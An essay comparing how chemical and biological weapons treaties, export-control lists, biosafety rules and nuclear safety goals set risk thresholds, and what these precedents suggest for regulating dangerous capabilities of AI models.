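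- If it is on Schedule 1, production is illegal. The site would be making 150 times what the whole country may hold.
- If it is an unscheduled organic chemical, the site declares it only if it contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and gets no routine inspection either way.

If the Schedule 3 site expands to 250 tonnes, the OPCW may pick it at random for inspection. Inspectors must give five days' notice and may stay for 24 hours unless the country agrees to more. At Schedule 2 sites above the inspection level, they must give two days' notice and may stay for four days. Every such site gets a first visit, when inspectors assess the danger it poses and decide how often to return. They consider the toxicity and quantity of the chemicals and how easily the owner could convert the plant to making weapons.

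The treaty also limits inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites in each country to three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared, or 20 a year, whichever is lower. A country with 100 declared sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections a year. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites, so in a country with 1,000 sites inspectors would see at most one in fifty each year. A government that suspects a particular site can demand a challenge inspection, regardless of what the site makes or how much. The accused state cannot refuse, though the OPCW's executive council can stop a frivolous request by a three-quarters vote.

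Declaration takes little enough effort to cover thousands of sites, and inspectors use the declarations to decide where to go. *Thresholds*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, tells companies that many sites that file declarations are not open to inspection, and that the inspection threshold is generally ten times the declaration threshold. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 chemicals but less than seven for Schedule 3.

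Trade rules are also stricter for the higher grades. Rautenbach and Kumar explain that members may sell Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only to other members, and that both sides must notify the OPCW 30 days before a Schedule 1 shipment. Members may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members if the buying government certifies what they are for. The OPCW compares what sellers and buyers report, and the two figures have often differed. Some differences have innocent causes, such as a cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January. Countries also understood "import" and "export" differently, so members adopted common definitions in 2008, eleven years after the treaty entered into force.

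### Bargaining in Geneva

Forty countries negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, where every decision needed consensus. From 1984 they worked on a "rolling text", a draft that they updated each session, with disputed words in brackets. Until 1987 the main obstacle was inspection. Western governments wanted inspectors to be able to go anywhere at short notice, and the Soviet Union rejected this as too intrusive. It accepted such inspections in August 1987, as Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms took hold.

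Governments then had to decide how much of the chemical industry to check. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), by the chairman of the talks, describes three camps. One wanted "deep and narrow" coverage, with thorough checks on a few dangerous plants. Another wanted "broad and shallow" coverage, with light checks on many. A third wanted to check only the plants that made scheduled chemicals.

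The chairman gave each camp something. Schedule 2 plants got the closest attention in ordinary industry. Plants making unscheduled chemicals had to declare themselves, but inspections would start only in the fourth year, when members would know how the other checks were working. He set the inspection level for Schedule 3 at 200 tonnes, near the high end of the figures under discussion, and left out companies that only use those chemicals. That level was a compromise over workload and intrusion and was not based on the amount an army would need, but it has lasted. Under the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), companies must still declare Schedule 3 production above 30 tonnes, and the guidance on unscheduled chemicals also uses the original levels.

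Countries also bargained over individual chemicals, and the written criteria guided the argument but did not settle it. Some countries wanted botulinum toxin on Schedule 2 because the biological treaty had no inspectors to look for it. The chairman removed it because most delegations thought the two toxins on Schedule 1 were enough to show that the treaty covered toxins. One proposal would have taken six chemicals off Schedule 3, while other negotiators considered moving two of them to the stricter Schedule 2. Those two stayed on Schedule 3.

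### What the chemical industry gave and got

American chemical companies successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas. Some of them had made the gas in the First World War. But in 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American capacity, began to support a ban on chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) attributes the change largely to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image. The association's members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose, and they wanted to help write the rules rather than have others impose them.

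Their support had conditions. In October 1987 the association's board endorsed the treaty but asked Washington to protect trade secrets. According to UNIDIR, the board also opposed any expansion of the planned checks on industry and warned that no routine system could be foolproof. Two years later about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, where diplomats talked with representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. A group of industry associations then began meeting the negotiators regularly in Geneva.

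By June 1991 the American industry association and its foreign counterparts were proposing random inspections at any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their precursors, provided that the rules protected business secrets. Plants making the listed chemicals were mostly in Western countries, so wider coverage would spread the burden to competitors elsewhere. It would also make it harder for governments to hide weapons production in ordinary factories. The US government liked the idea at first, then worried that inspectors would enter secret military sites. Some developing countries feared for their young industries. The final treaty covers more plants than earlier drafts did but fewer than the industry had suggested.

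Governments ran trial inspections before they agreed on the rules of the chemical weapons treaty. In *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, a report for the US arms control agency, Ross, Sams and Wright (1991) analysed more than 40 trial inspections that countries had run at their own military and civilian sites. Soviet officials also visited two working commercial plants in the United States, an Akzo plant in West Virginia and a DuPont plant in New Jersey. East Germany tried the hardest kind, a challenge inspection at a chemical plant, and submitted its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990). Australia reported on a trial at a plant of the Schedule 3 or unscheduled type in February 1992, according to Conference on Disarmament records. Ross and colleagues also compared the draft treaty with a Swedish plan for inspecting industry and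 found little difference in cost.

Companies won substantial protections. The treaty requires advance notice of inspections, limits their length and has a separate annex on confidential information. Owners can cover sensitive equipment, and many production figures go to the OPCW only as ranges. The Office of Technology Assessment thought inspections might only marginally increase the risk of industrial espionage, since a determined competitor had many other ways to spy. Companies have also kept a formal place in the system through a 2014 decision by members, which gives the chemical industry and scientists an agenda item at every annual conference (OPCW, 2018).

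These concessions weakened inspections but probably made the treaty possible. The United States had about 20,000 chemical plants, roughly a third of world capacity, and determined opposition from their owners could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. The 1991 proposal also suggests that the industry did more than defend itself, since it would have exposed many more plants to inspection.

### Lists drawn up by suppliers

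Exporting countries keep lists of their own, separate from the treaty. After a UN team confirmed in 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, governments learned that Iraq had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Australia invited other exporters to coordinate their controls, and they first met in 1985. The Australia Group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union, and it is not based on a treaty. Members decide by consensus on a common list of precursors, disease agents and equipment, and each government requires its own companies to obtain a licence before exporting anything on it. Members also promise to consult one another before approving a sale that another member has refused.

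The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, has 48 members and two lists. The first covers goods made specially for nuclear use. It is usually called the "trigger list" because a sale triggers a demand for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. The second covers goods with both nuclear and civilian uses. The group added it in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had acquired for its bomb programme.

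Supplier countries can act quickly because they don't need the buyers' consent. The US president ordered stricter controls on precursors in November 1990, when the Geneva talks still had almost two years to run (GAO, 1991). Members first amended the treaty's lists in 2019, 22 years after it entered into force (OPCW, *Declarations Handbook 2013*). The Australia Group changed its lists repeatedly in those years, and in early 2020 it added 24 precursors at once.

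The countries that face the restrictions have no vote on them. During the treaty talks, some governments argued that members that had accepted inspection should be able to buy chemicals freely, while others insisted on a sovereign right to control their exports. The compromise text bars restrictions on peaceful trade that are "inconsistent with the object and purpose" of the treaty, and each side could read that wording in its own favour. The chairman believed that separate controls against chemical weapons would lose their legitimacy as the treaty succeeded. In August 1992 the Australia Group promised to review its controls with the aim of lifting them for treaty members in full compliance, but the group still exists.

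A supplier group can also make exceptions for political reasons. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under American pressure, let its members sell nuclear goods to India, which had never joined the NPT. The effectiveness of a supplier list also depends on how much of the market the group's members control, and neither China, the world's largest chemical producer, nor Russia belongs to the Australia Group.

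Advanced chips are the obvious product to put on such a list for AI. The United States began restricting exports of these chips to China in October 2022 without a treaty, and tightened the rules a year later. China had no part in drafting those rules, so they are a poor starting point for a threshold that both countries would accept.

### What carries over to AI

The schedules grade chemicals by both danger and lawful use. The computation thresholds in AI law use only one factor, and companies' own tiers of AI risk mostly rise with danger alone. Regulators could grade the abilities of AI models as the schedules grade chemicals. Detailed help with making a nerve agent would go in the top grade, because hardly anyone needs it for lawful work. Finding unknown software flaws might go in a lower grade, because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do.

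The duties could then rise with the grade. A developer whose model had a widely used but risky ability might only have to declare it and accept an occasional random check. For a top-grade ability, a government might allow work only at a few approved laboratories under constant monitoring, as the treaty does for Schedule 1 chemicals. A broad ban on hostile use would apply to every model, including those with dangerous abilities nobody had thought to list. Regulators could keep the list short, since leaving an ability off would not make its misuse legal.

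However, weighing ordinary use can leave dangerous chemicals with lighter checks. Phosgene gets them despite how poisonous it is, mainly because factories need it and stricter checks would disrupt too much trade. The most profitable abilities of AI models would tend to get lighter checks for the same reason, even if they were among the most dangerous. AI companies also have more to lose than the chemical companies had. American manufacturers had already given up making chemical weapons when they endorsed the ban, but limits on AI would affect the main product of the companies whose help regulators need.

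A chemical's fixed identity is the hardest feature of these lists to reproduce for AI. Sarin has the same structure in every laboratory, and a chemist can test a sample for it. But a model's owner can change what it is able to do by training it further, connecting it to a search engine or laboratory software, or letting it work on a problem for longer, so a model in a low grade may belong in a higher one within days. Quantity also means little for models, because they are so easy to copy.

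The treaty does have one rule for a substance whose danger depends on what someone does to it next. Companies generally don't have to declare a mixture that contains only a little of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, but they may have to if the chemical would be easy to recover and there is enough of it to pose a risk. AI regulators could apply a similar test to a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. If a user could undo that training in an afternoon, regulators would grade the model as if it had never been trained to refuse.

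## Why biology has a ban but no agreed thresholds

Quantity limits are harder to apply to disease agents than to chemicals because a small sample of an agent can be grown into a large one. Diplomats spent six and a half years trying to add lists, amounts and declarations like those used for chemicals to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but the talks collapsed in 2001. The thresholds biologists do work under come mostly from scientists who worried about accidents and from governments that fund research.

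### Why amounts mean so little

Governments had little interest in verifying compliance when they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention around 1970. Many military planners doubted that biological weapons were reliable, President Nixon had ended the American programme in November 1969, and the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors. The negotiators left chemical weapons for a later treaty because armies valued them more, which meant a ban on them would need verification.

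There was also no obvious threshold to set for quantities of microbes, because limiting the amount a laboratory holds would not limit how much it could grow. A microbe that divides every half hour multiplies about a thousandfold in five hours, so a laboratory could hold less than any agreed amount in the morning and far more by the evening.

Toxins, which are poisons made by living things, are an exception because they do not reproduce. American law exempts laboratories from registration if they hold only small amounts of a listed toxin, but it has no such exemption for listed bacteria or viruses.

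Defensive work makes the problem worse because it can look just like weapons work from outside. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to test whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The factory made only harmless microbes, and officials called the project defensive. If American inspectors had found the same factory in Iraq, they would probably have called it evidence of a weapons programme.

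### What the ban missed in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that took charge of the treaty's official records, began a new weapons programme based on genetic engineering at about the time it signed. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971 and the start of the programme around 1972. The documents are still secret, so this account rests largely on scientists who worked in the civilian half of the programme and had no access to top-level decisions.

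*Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military sites and nearly 50 scientific institutes and factories in the programme. The civilian sites worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and a supposedly civilian drug company called Biopreparat. Foreign governments learned the programme's full extent only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

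One strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme had come in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States doubted this and complained, but no international body had the right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Under Vladimir Putin, according to Zilinskas, senior officials have gone back to calling the programme defensive.

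The Soviet Union was also suspicious of the United States. In the late 1960s the US government fed it false hints of a secret American biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, reports their view that this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their biological weapons work. Because there were no inspectors, neither government could have used inspection findings to disprove such a belief.

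Declarations and visits might not have exposed the programme, since visitors to a vaccine factory might have noticed nothing wrong. But the Soviet government would have had to declare dozens of sites and explain them to visitors, or leave them out and risk a defector naming one. A declared site, or a defector's report of an undeclared one, would have given other governments something specific to ask about.

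### The attempt to add lists and amounts

In September 1991, before Yeltsin's admission, BWC members asked a group of government experts whether anyone could verify the treaty. The experts met four times in Geneva under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) examines 21 possible measures, from reading scientific journals and studying satellite images to interviewing staff and taking samples. The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably tell permitted work from forbidden work, but that some combinations could help. They cited declarations most often as a useful part of a combination.

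Many of the measures also required an agreed list of agents, but the experts found such lists "difficult to construct at this stage". They had more encouraging evidence on trade secrets from two trial inspections, one held by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and the other by Britain at a small pharmaceutical plant. All three countries reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets, although they had run the trials and chosen the sites themselves.

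In 1994 members set up a new group to negotiate a binding protocol to the treaty. Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce part of its mandate, which called for measures that were reliable but "as non-intrusive as possible". Under the mandate, negotiators also had to consider lists of agents and their "threshold quantities".

Countries negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) disagreed about whether to set thresholds. An early draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group has a heading for thresholds and two paragraphs under it, all in the square brackets that negotiators use to mark disputed text. One paragraph would let each country store set amounts of listed agents for developing protection against biological weapons, with the figures to follow in an annex. The other rejects thresholds as having "no value for this Protocol".

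A footnote records the argument over whether to set permitted amounts. Opponents said that nobody can define a peaceful amount without knowing what the work is for, and that growing microbes could exceed any limit within hours. They also feared that a country could hide an offensive programme behind an approved defensive amount, and argued that even a tiny quantity could break the treaty if its owner meant harm. Supporters replied that verification was impossible without amounts, that the mandate mentioned them, and that Article I would still ban everything it banned before.

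The opponents had the stronger argument. A permitted amount of plutonium is useful because inspectors can relate it to a bomb, whereas a permitted amount of a living agent would mostly have given its owner an excuse to keep it. But their argument was about amounts and did not settle which laboratories should have to declare themselves, so negotiators looked for other proxies. The same draft would have required a declaration from every laboratory with the highest level of containment, which uses sealed rooms and filtered air to protect people outside. It also proposed declarations from large producers that did not work with listed agents, but left open whether "large" meant 100 litres of fermenting capacity or 1,000.

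By early 2001 the draft was 343 pages long and full of brackets. In March Tóth replaced it with a 218-page compromise. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, compared the two versions line by line:

- The list of agents stayed, but only to determine who had to declare what. The text stated that the list was not exhaustive, so unlisted agents still fell under the ban.
- Amounts survived only as "transparency thresholds". Defence laboratories would report roughly how much biological material they had held in the previous year, in ranges, with no upper limit.
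- Laboratories with the second-highest level of containment had to declare themselves only if they had more than 100 square metres of working area and did certain kinds of work, such as making vaccines.
- Countries would also declare any offensive programme they had run since 1946, up to the date when they joined the treaty.

The compromise used its list much as the chemical treaty uses its schedules, but with criteria a visitor could see (floor space, containment and type of work) instead of quantities in tonnes.

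### The American rejection and the replies

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that no changes would make it acceptable. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that many delegates were shocked because he had rejected the idea of a binding protocol as well as the draft.

His main argument, set out in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that the negotiators had wrongly modelled the protocol on the chemical weapons treaty. The chemicals needed to make chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, which inspectors can visit regularly, and an undeclared plant looks suspicious. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of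 thousands, and they kept opening, closing and moving. Visitors would therefore see a nearly random sample of a nearly random sample, mostly in rich countries that were unlikely to cheat.

He added that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce reliable information and would put secrets at risk. For instance, a drug company's total capacity can reveal how large it expects its market to be. The United States also had the largest biological defence programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to lose from disclosure.

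The longest reply came from Pearson, Dando and Sims, who called the American reasoning illogical in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001). More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries active in the talks had just backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision. They saw the protocol as one strand in a "web of deterrence", alongside export controls, vaccines and the threat of punishment, and argued that no strand had to be enough by itself. Of the more than 450 working papers that countries had submitted, they counted 16 from the United States and 78 from South Africa. The United States had proposed a list of agents in one of its papers.

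Other American experts thought the flaws were worth accepting. James Leonard, a former ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, told Congress two weeks before the rejection that the protocol was clearly imperfect but that completing it would still make the United States safer.

Mahley was probably right that visits would seldom catch a careful cheat, and his comparison with the chemical industry was accurate. But he overstated how random the selection was. The sites that had to be declared included defence programmes and the laboratories with the strongest containment, which are sensible places to start. He also set a standard that would be hard to meet even under the chemical treaty, since its inspectors visit only a small share of ordinary chemical plants each year. The trial inspections of the early 1990s weakened his point about trade secrets but provided little evidence about the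 risk to secret defence work.

Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* links the collapse to the American decision, but the talks might have failed anyway. The Acronym Institute recorded that China disliked Tóth's proposals on declaration triggers, visits, investigations and trade, and that Russia found several of his positions unacceptable. Iran, Pakistan and Libya were also critical. Backing a text as a basis for decision is easier than signing it, and the American rejection meant that these governments never had to decide whether to sign.

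### The talks in 2026

Without a protocol, members have relied on voluntary annual reports about such things as high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. Nobody checks the reports, and in many years more than half the members have not sent one.

BWC members returned to verification in 2022, when they created a working group that decides by consensus and covers seven topics, including compliance, scientific change and help for poorer countries. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account by the analyst Richard Guthrie, names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. In August 2026 the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, 25 years after rejecting a binding protocol. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies controls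 on trade in biological materials as another deep dispute, with some countries wanting easier access and others insisting on their right to refuse a sale.

By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no part of the report binds anyone until members accept all of it. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The group's last five working days are scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and its findings go to a review conference in 2027.

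Even full agreement on the draft would not produce thresholds. The draft would set up two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to organise cooperation. On verification, it mostly lists what future discussions might cover.

### Containment levels after Asilomar

Biologists had meanwhile developed thresholds for accidents. In 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different species, because nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could restart.

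They sorted experiments into four levels of estimated risk, from minimal to high, and matched each with stronger precautions, such as physical barriers and the use of microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They said a few experiments should wait until better facilities existed, including work with highly dangerous microbes and batches larger than 10 litres if the product might be harmful. Limits on quantity make more sense here than in arms control, because a large batch is harder to contain whatever its owner intends.

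In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology research, turned the scheme into rules that set four levels of physical containment. Laboratories in many countries now use similar levels, and Tóth's draft used them in its rules on who had to declare.

Asilomar succeeded partly because the problem was narrow. Scientists wanted to resume their work, most of them depended on public grants, and a funder could enforce the rules by withholding money. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Containment levels protect the public from careless laboratory work, but they don't prevent weapons development, because a weapons programme can have excellent containment.

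### Why the WHO moved away from fixed groups

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a related system in its first *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* in 1983. The manual described four risk groups for microbes, based mainly on how ill they make people, how easily they spread and whether a treatment exists.

| Risk group | Danger to the laboratory worker | Danger to the community |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or low | None or low |
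| 2 | Moderate | Low |
| 3 | High | Low |
| 4 | High | High |

The WHO left each country to assign microbes to risk groups, because a disease that is common and treatable in one place may be neither in another. The same microbe could therefore belong to different groups in different countries.

People also came to assume that a microbe's risk group determined the containment level, so that a group 3 microbe automatically required a level 3 laboratory. This can lead to too much containment or too little. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO advised that laboratories could run ordinary diagnostic tests on patients' samples with less containment than they needed to grow the virus, because the tests carried a lower chance of infection. Requiring the higher level for everything would have closed many testing laboratories in poorer countries, which cannot afford to build or maintain such rooms.

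The manual's fourth edition, in 2020, therefore dropped the fixed link. A laboratory now estimates the likelihood and severity of an accident based on the microbe, the procedure and the skill of the staff. It then adds precautions to a basic set that everyone must follow. This approach reflects the real risk more closely but is harder for an outsider to check. An inspector can see at once whether a group 3 microbe is in a level 3 room, but needs time and expertise to judge a laboratory's own assessment. Two competent laboratories may also reach different answers.

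### Defining research by its expected outcome

American officials faced a harder version of the problem because they wanted to control microbes that did not exist yet. In 2011 two research teams announced that they had made bird flu viruses that spread more easily between mammals. The teams wanted to learn which natural changes to watch for. Critics feared that such a virus could escape or give someone a model for a weapon. A 2012 policy started from a list of 15 agents, but officials could not list microbes that nobody had made. Later rules relied more on what an experiment was likely to produce.

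| Measure | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work reasonably anticipated to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | No new federal funding; researchers asked to stop voluntarily |
| 2017 framework | Work reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease | Expert review by the health department before it funds the work |
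| 2024 policy | Work on listed agents, or on any pathogen with pandemic potential, reasonably anticipated to have certain results | Review by the institution and the funder, with a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2025 executive order | Work that could have significant consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" one of seven results | Federal funding suspended until a new policy is ready |

Whether a project was sent for review depended on how people read the words "reasonably anticipated". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in January 2023 that the health department had given its funding agencies no standard for interpreting them. Only a handful of projects had reached the department's review. This could mean that few dangerous projects existed, or that researchers and funders seldom predicted danger. Researchers had an incentive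 to predict a harmless result, because it spared them a long review.

The 2024 policy tried to fix this with a definition. An outcome counted if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they were not confident of it. Results that were possible but highly unlikely did not count. The policy gave no percentage, so experts could still disagree about whether an outcome was highly unlikely or had a non-trivial likelihood.

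One grant had a numerical threshold. In 2016 the NIH decided that a project run by EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan, fell outside the pause, but it required the researchers to stop and tell the NIH if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018 and that the data did not show the growth described in the condition. The number was clear, but the two sides had not settled how to measure growth.

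President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 US policy on risky pathogen research on 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect. His order also barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, including China. The order's definition covers research activities that "seek or achieve" certain outcomes, so it includes accidental results that a forecast may miss, but only after the dangerous microbe exists. The White House missed the 120-day deadline for the new policy, which left laboratories with a broad definition and no detailed rules for applying it. In the meantime, the NIH suspended dozens of projects.

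### A line drawn before the capability exists

In a December 2024 article in *Science*, 38 scientists asked colleagues not to create mirror life. Many biological molecules come in left-handed or right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same hand for each main type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite hand throughout. The scientists feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and that few natural enemies could limit its spread.

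Nobody can make a mirror organism yet, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards one and gave up that goal. The scientists proposed that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. It also fills a gap in the BWC, which would ban a mirror bacterium held as a weapon but not one created out of curiosity.

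The proposed norm against creating mirror-image organisms has had an easier start than most such limits. It forbids something clearly defined that no company sells, and researchers can still study single mirror-image molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs. Some scientists also want to rule out certain earlier steps, because the last step may be quick once the others are complete. Others reply that the danger is distant and uncertain, and that broad limits would stop useful chemistry. The norm is still voluntary, and no government or company determined to continue has yet tested it.

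### What this means for AI thresholds

Quantity is as poor a guide to the danger of AI models as it is to the danger of microbes. AI developers also face the same problem as biologists in defensive work, because a team that tests whether a model can help with an attack does much of what an attacker would do. Most of the developers' thresholds, including those for biological risks, therefore describe what a model could enable someone to do, so they depend on a prediction, as the American pathogen rules do.

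*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that several leading companies recently restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious test, and the IAEA defines its significant quantity in much the same way. But the result depends heavily on who applies the test. A company that runs few tests may find nothing to worry about, just as a researcher who expects a harmless result avoids review. Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum where developers and outside security experts decide together which capabilities need limits. They drew their proposals from a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar in April 2026.

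AI developers can test a finished model before releasing it, whereas nobody can ethically test whether a new virus would cause a pandemic. Regulators could require developers to obtain a written forecast before training, made or checked by someone outside the company, then test the model during training, and stop and report if it exceeds the forecast. The EcoHealth grant had a condition of this kind, and the dispute over it is a good reason to agree on the test as well as the numerical threshold.

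Mirror life is harder to compare with AI because a laboratory could make a mirror bacterium only through years of deliberate work, which scientists can recognise and refuse to do. A dangerous skill in an AI model may appear as a by-product of training it to be generally useful. Developers would find it hard to keep a promise never to build a model with that skill unless they could predict its appearance early enough to stop.

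## Setting a limit on the probability of disaster: civil nuclear safety

Regulators of nuclear power plants use figures for the maximum probability of disaster, but none of the three weapons treaties sets one. People who want a limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe often cite these figures. A plant can meet every rule about pumps and alarms and still have some chance of melting down. A government that sets a tolerability limit decides how large that remaining chance may be.

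American regulators of the 1950s and 1960s did not set a limit on the probability of disaster. They imagined a few severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each and checked that the reactor could withstand it. Nobody had enough operating experience to calculate how likely an accident was, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2025. Officials did not estimate the remaining risk before concluding that a plant posed no "undue risk".

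### Farmer's curve

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging each possible accident by its probability as well as its size. Engineers would plot each accident's expected frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine-131 it would release. Farmer drew a line sloping down across the graph, so that larger releases had to be less frequent. If an accident fell above the line, the designers had to make it rarer or smaller.

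The slope of the line determines how much rarer a large accident has to be. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, a review printed in 1981, give Farmer's slope as −1.5 on a graph where each step along either axis is a factor of ten. An accident that releases ten times as much must therefore be about 32 times rarer (10 to the power of 1.5). Suppose the line allows a release of 1,000 curies, a unit of radioactivity, once in 1,000 years:

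- A release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years averages 1 curie a year.
- A release of 10,000 curies may happen once in about 32,000 years, which averages 0.3 curies a year.
- A release of 100,000 curies may happen once in a million years, which averages 0.1 curies a year.

Farmer was therefore stricter about large accidents than their average release would justify. Later British papers changed the slope to −1, which allows the same average release at every size. Engineers cannot determine the right slope by measurement, because the choice depends on whether one accident that kills a thousand people is worse than a thousand accidents that kill one person each.

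Farmer also proposed an overall limit of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year, or one death for every 100 years that a reactor runs. A reactor that stays within the curve could still exceed this limit, because the same release would harm far more people near a city than in a desert. Lindell warned in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* that people sometimes read such a curve as a forecast of how likely accidents of each size are, when it only marks the combinations of size and likelihood that its author considers unacceptable.

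To use the curve, engineers needed a way to estimate the frequency of accidents that had never happened. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first to do this on a large scale, as Jackson and colleagues recount. It broke each accident into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. For example, if a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pumps fail one time in 100, the two together should happen once in 100,000 years.

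The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. If a flood that comes once in 2,000 years would both break the pipe and disable the pumps, the accident would be at least fifty times as frequent as first calculated. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent, a Canadian proposal of 1978 guarded against this kind of optimism by requiring the calculation to assume that a safety system would be unavailable at least one-thousandth of the time, however reliable its designer thought it was.

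### Britain's difference between tolerable and acceptable

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a planned reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk, asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, to publish the levels of nuclear risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so in 1988 and revised its answer after a second inquiry. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) distinguishes an acceptable risk, which people are prepared to take more or less as it is, from a tolerable one, which they accept only for the sake of some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it and expecting it to be reduced when possible.

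| Yearly risk of death for one person | How HSE used the figure | Everyday risk of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear | Working in the riskier jobs in mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | A benchmark for the public near new nuclear stations | Working in the safest parts of industry |
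| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | Being electrocuted at home |

When a plant's risk lies between the limit and the broadly acceptable level, the owner must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Suppose a plant exposes its nearest neighbour to a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000. The owner would have to fit a cheap valve that halved the risk, but could refuse to rebuild the whole plant for a slight further reduction if they showed that the cost was out of proportion to the benefit.

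HSE based the limits on risks that people already ran. A risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the highest that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, although fishermen, divers and helicopter pilots faced higher risks. HSE thought the limit for the public had to be at least ten times stricter, since people demand much more protection from risks they have not chosen.

Griesmeyer and Okrent had already questioned this reasoning because it assumes that people accepted past risks and knew how large they were. They thought neither assumption was generally true. A miner, for example, may take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby. The comparisons still help to show how large a risk is, but they cannot prove that anyone ought to bear it. HSE accepted part of this point, writing that the final judgement belonged to Parliament and the public.

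A limit on the risk to each person is also a poor guide to the risk of a disaster that affects a whole region. HSE therefore looked at other large hazards. After safety improvements at the industrial sites on Canvey Island, on the Thames, the yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000. Engineers had designed the Thames Barrier to keep the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE calculated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would have about the same chance of killing some hundreds of people as the Canvey Island sites.

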